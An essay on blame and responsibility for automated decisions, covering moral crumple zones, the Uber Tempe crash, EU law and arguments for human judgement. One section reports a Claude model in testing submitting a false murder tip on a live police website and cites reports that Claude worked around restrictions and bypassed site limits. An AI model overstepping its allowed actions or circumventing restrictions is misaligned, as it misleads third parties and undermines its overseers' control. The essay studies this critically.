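Even when many people are responsible for a decision, the blame can fall on the wrong ones. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest person. The dairy operator whose colleagues held him fully responsible for obeying a false alert is close to an example.

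The best-known test case is the 2018 crash in Tempe that Parks discussed, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road at night. In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents in the United States, reported on the causes of the crash.

Uber had not designed its software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever its own software was driving. It had also built in a one-second delay before the software reacted to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. Managers could review recordings of the drivers but rarely did.

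Even so, the board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. Rafaela Vasquez had been looking at her phone during the trip, and the board found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

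Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

Elish's idea fits the result, since Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, was the only person convicted. It fits the facts less well if the term "moral crumple zone" covers only people who had little control. Vasquez had no say in the design of the software or of her job, but she was the only person who could have braked in the last few seconds.

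People who monitor a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had reason to expect this when it left its drivers alone in the cars. Its managers could have changed the conditions that made a lapse likely. Vasquez's fault does not reduce theirs, because blame is not a fixed amount. She may have deserved the blame she received, but others received too little.

The patient's surgeon could end up in a clearer version of this position. Suppose the hospital gives him two minutes to approve each of the assistant's plans and notes every rejection in his performance review. He is formally allowed to refuse. If a plan goes wrong, his signature will identify him as the person who made the decision, although the hospital had made it very hard for him to decide anything.

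The way people talk about AI can also shift blame. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) summarises an experiment by Petersen and Almor on cases in which an AI system caused harm. Some descriptions presented the system as an agent ("Dr. AI advised…") and others as a tool that somebody used to give advice. The wording significantly changed how people assigned responsibility, especially if they had little experience of such systems. Lo Bue and colleagues infer that describing AI as an agent, as marketing often does, may move perceived responsibility away from developers and towards users and the systems themselves.

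This experiment gives some support to Timaite and Castelle's earlier warning that calling an AI system a partner would protect its makers. The experiment concerned harm, so it does not show how people divide credit when a decision turns out well. It also measured opinions, and people familiar with AI may resist the wording but still misjudge who was at fault.

### A tip that nobody chose to send

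On 18 July 2026 a Claude model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They found that the website had marked it as spam and that it had never reached investigators.

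No person seems to have chosen the website, the murder or the idea of submitting a tip, but people at Anthropic did choose to let a model make up tasks and perform them on live websites that belonged to others. Some of the pages were bound to have forms, and a false entry in some forms could do harm. Someone who lets a dog loose in gardens picked at random cannot excuse himself by saying that he did not pick the particular garden. So although this case is as strong a candidate for a responsibility gap as any recent one, on Köhler's account it raises an ordinary question about how carefully people used an instrument.

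Nyholm's account is harder to apply. The model acted only partly on its own initiative, because Anthropic set the general goal and the model supplied the particular goal of reporting something about a murder. Whoever was supervising it did not stop the form from going out. If supervision means only being able to look through the records later, the supervisor was not present to intervene, as the adult in Nyholm's bank robbery example is.

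Anthropic is answerable because it ran the test and, as an organisation that forms judgements and acts on them, can give an account of itself even if no single employee did wrong. It owes that account to the police, who said in a statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and arguably to the murder victim's family. Whether any employee is to blame depends on facts missing from the public reports, such as whether the team had considered blocking the model from submitting forms.

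Liability is a separate question, because the tip went straight to spam and probably did the police very little harm, which was partly luck. If detectives had spent a week on it, the test would have been just as careless, but the consequences would have been worse.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of behaviour, all with "minimal real-world impact" so far. The company attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. That explanation does not obviously fit the tip, since anyone can fill in a public form without working around a restriction. A better explanation might be that the model did not recognise that this form was unsuitable for practice.

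Anthropic notified the government agencies whose websites were involved and said it was changing how it trains Claude. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. These steps meet its responsibility for the future fairly well. The police could still reasonably ask why they heard nothing for eleven weeks.

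### What European law requires

European Union law addresses some of these matters in advance. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data.

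Article 22 of the GDPR would probably apply if the hospital's software added up two scores and booked the patient's treatment without anyone reviewing the result, but it would not apply if the surgeon weighed the scores and decided for himself. The surgeon's signature alone would not be enough to avoid Article 22, because European data protection authorities require the human involvement to be meaningful. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a recommendation that a surgeon nearly always follows might count as one.

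Coeckelbergh complained in 2019 that the GDPR gave people a right to information about automated decisions but not to an explanation. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result about them. A copy of the algorithm would not be enough, because most people could not understand it.

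Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much. She must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

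As adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Software sold to recommend treatments would probably fall into the later group, but a general-purpose chatbot that a patient asks about surgery might not count as high-risk.

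Article 14 would give some protection to a surgeon who has two minutes to review each plan, because it requires effective oversight, and oversight under those conditions is hardly effective. But it protects people only if regulators examine working conditions as well as the software. A hospital that merely named the surgeon as the overseer would create a moral crumple zone, where the surgeon takes the blame for errors they had little chance to catch.

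Neither law specifies who is to blame when a decision goes wrong, but a new EU directive on product liability makes it easier to obtain compensation. It counts software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone at the company was careless. The directive can make a company pay for harms that, on Köhler's account, are nobody's fault.

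### Must a human being bear the weight?

Rules about oversight and liability mostly deal with what happens when a system makes a mistake. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that handing some decisions to an AI system would be wrong even if the system always reached the same conclusions as human experts. The argument concerns high-stakes decisions by people who already have duties to those affected, as a judge does to a defendant or a doctor to a patient.

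Susienka holds that a defendant sentenced to life in prison deserves a decision from somebody who understands what the sentence will mean for him. That person must endorse the judgement and feel its seriousness, which Susienka calls bearing its moral weight. Doing so shows what the philosopher Stephen Darwall named recognition respect, the respect owed to people simply as human moral agents. On this view, an AI system cannot show this respect because it has no self-consciousness and does not share our vulnerability. An official who only reads out the system's result does not show it either.

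Susienka adds that people who hand over such decisions harm themselves. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the person in front of her may come to ask whether the law is just. If judges and citizens stop making these decisions, they may lose the habit of asking. Susienka therefore supports a right to a human decision in at least some cases, and would leave the choice of cases to public debate.

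The argument accounts for something missing from the four kinds of responsibility. A company could accept liability for an automated sentence, and an official could explain it clearly, without anyone having decided that this man should go to prison. The point applies differently to the patient, because the decision concerns her own body. If her surgeon refuses to operate, she can reasonably expect him to have made that judgement himself. But when she chooses between treatments, she should bear the weight of the decision, and she may want help with it.

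The most serious objection is that recognition can deprive other people of their freedom or health. Suppose judges wrongly keep 100 of every 1,000 defendants in jail before trial, and an AI system would wrongly keep only 60. If the city keeps its judges, a human being decides all 1,000 cases, but 40 more defendants are wrongly jailed, and it would be hard to convince them that the city had shown them greater respect.

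Susienka has replies, though they don't remove the difficulty. The first is that what counts as a wrong decision depends partly on values that designers build into the system. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. A total of 60 errors would therefore not show who was affected. Susienka also objects that a statistical judgement treats a person as a member of a group, and that we learn nothing about an individual case from a probability. This objection goes too far, because the difference between a risk of 2% and one of 8% was important information for the patient about her own prospects. Experienced judges also generalise from people they have seen before.

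A judge could see the system's prediction, hear the defendant and then make the decision herself, but Susienka doubts that this compromise would work, because people under pressure to save time seldom overrule a machine. Karen Yeung warned in a 2019 study for the Council of Europe that such people risk becoming "moral crumple zones", blamed for a system's failures despite having little control over it. A judge could avoid that only if she had the time and freedom to disagree. But if the system is more accurate, some of her disagreements will be mistakes, as they were for the students who trusted their own eyesight over a better classifier, and her freedom to disagree may bring back some of the errors that the system was meant to prevent.

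Susienka accepts that a society might sometimes decide that this sacrifice is too great, and would not stop people from choosing an AI judge. Someone who has faced prejudice in court might well prefer one. If people can give up the right to a human decision, the 40 defendants could each choose which risk to run. S, the unconscious woman who left no instructions, cannot make that choice. Annoni thought that a predictor might make the decision easier for her family to bear. On Susienka's view, that relief would be concerning if it came from letting the prediction decide, because then nobody who loved her would have made the decision.
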